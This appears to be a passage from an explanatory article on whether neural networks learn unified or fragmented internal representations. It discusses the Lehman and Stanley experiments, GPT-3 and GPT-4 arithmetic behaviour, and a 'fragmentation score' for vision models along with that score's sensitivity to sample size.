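The benefit depends on what the network learns next. Lehman and Stanley trained networks on the absolute value task to change the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, using only positive numbers. The hand-built network kept its symmetry if the slope changed in at least five small steps, but a single large step damaged that symmetry. When the new target was a sawtooth wave, the hand-built network forgot more than the conventional one.

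Independent support is still limited. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both the original skull paper and the study on grokking, while Do and colleagues are a separate group. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran the breeding experiment with AI models choosing the pictures, but its stated aim was to recreate the original conditions, not the quality of the original's representations.

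For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behavioural evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total in all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. Separate adding mechanisms could cause this, but so could one mechanism that sometimes receives the wrong input. GPT-4 did not make the error, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged or merely that both now worked. Kumar and colleagues also cite the way the Claude model adds 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture, but the model's use of the same circuitry in very different contexts is evidence against it.

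*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) offers a more direct measure, the fragmentation score. The researchers divide images into $m$ groups, find a direction in the hidden states that changes a concept from one value to another within one group, and test whether it works in the others. For example, one might find the direction from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots and try it on pictures of apples. The score is the share of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of groups in which the direction found in the first group does not clearly beat a random baseline in the second. With four groups there are 12 pairs, so if the direction fails in 3, the score is 0.25.

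This score also depends on the amount of data. A pair counts as a failure unless its $p$-value is below $0.05/m^2$, which is about 0.003 for four groups. A real but modest effect with a $p$-value of 0.01 would therefore count as fragmentation, but might not if it were measured on more images. Evaluators who compare models this way need to use the same number of images for each model and report how well the direction transfers, as well as whether it passes the threshold.
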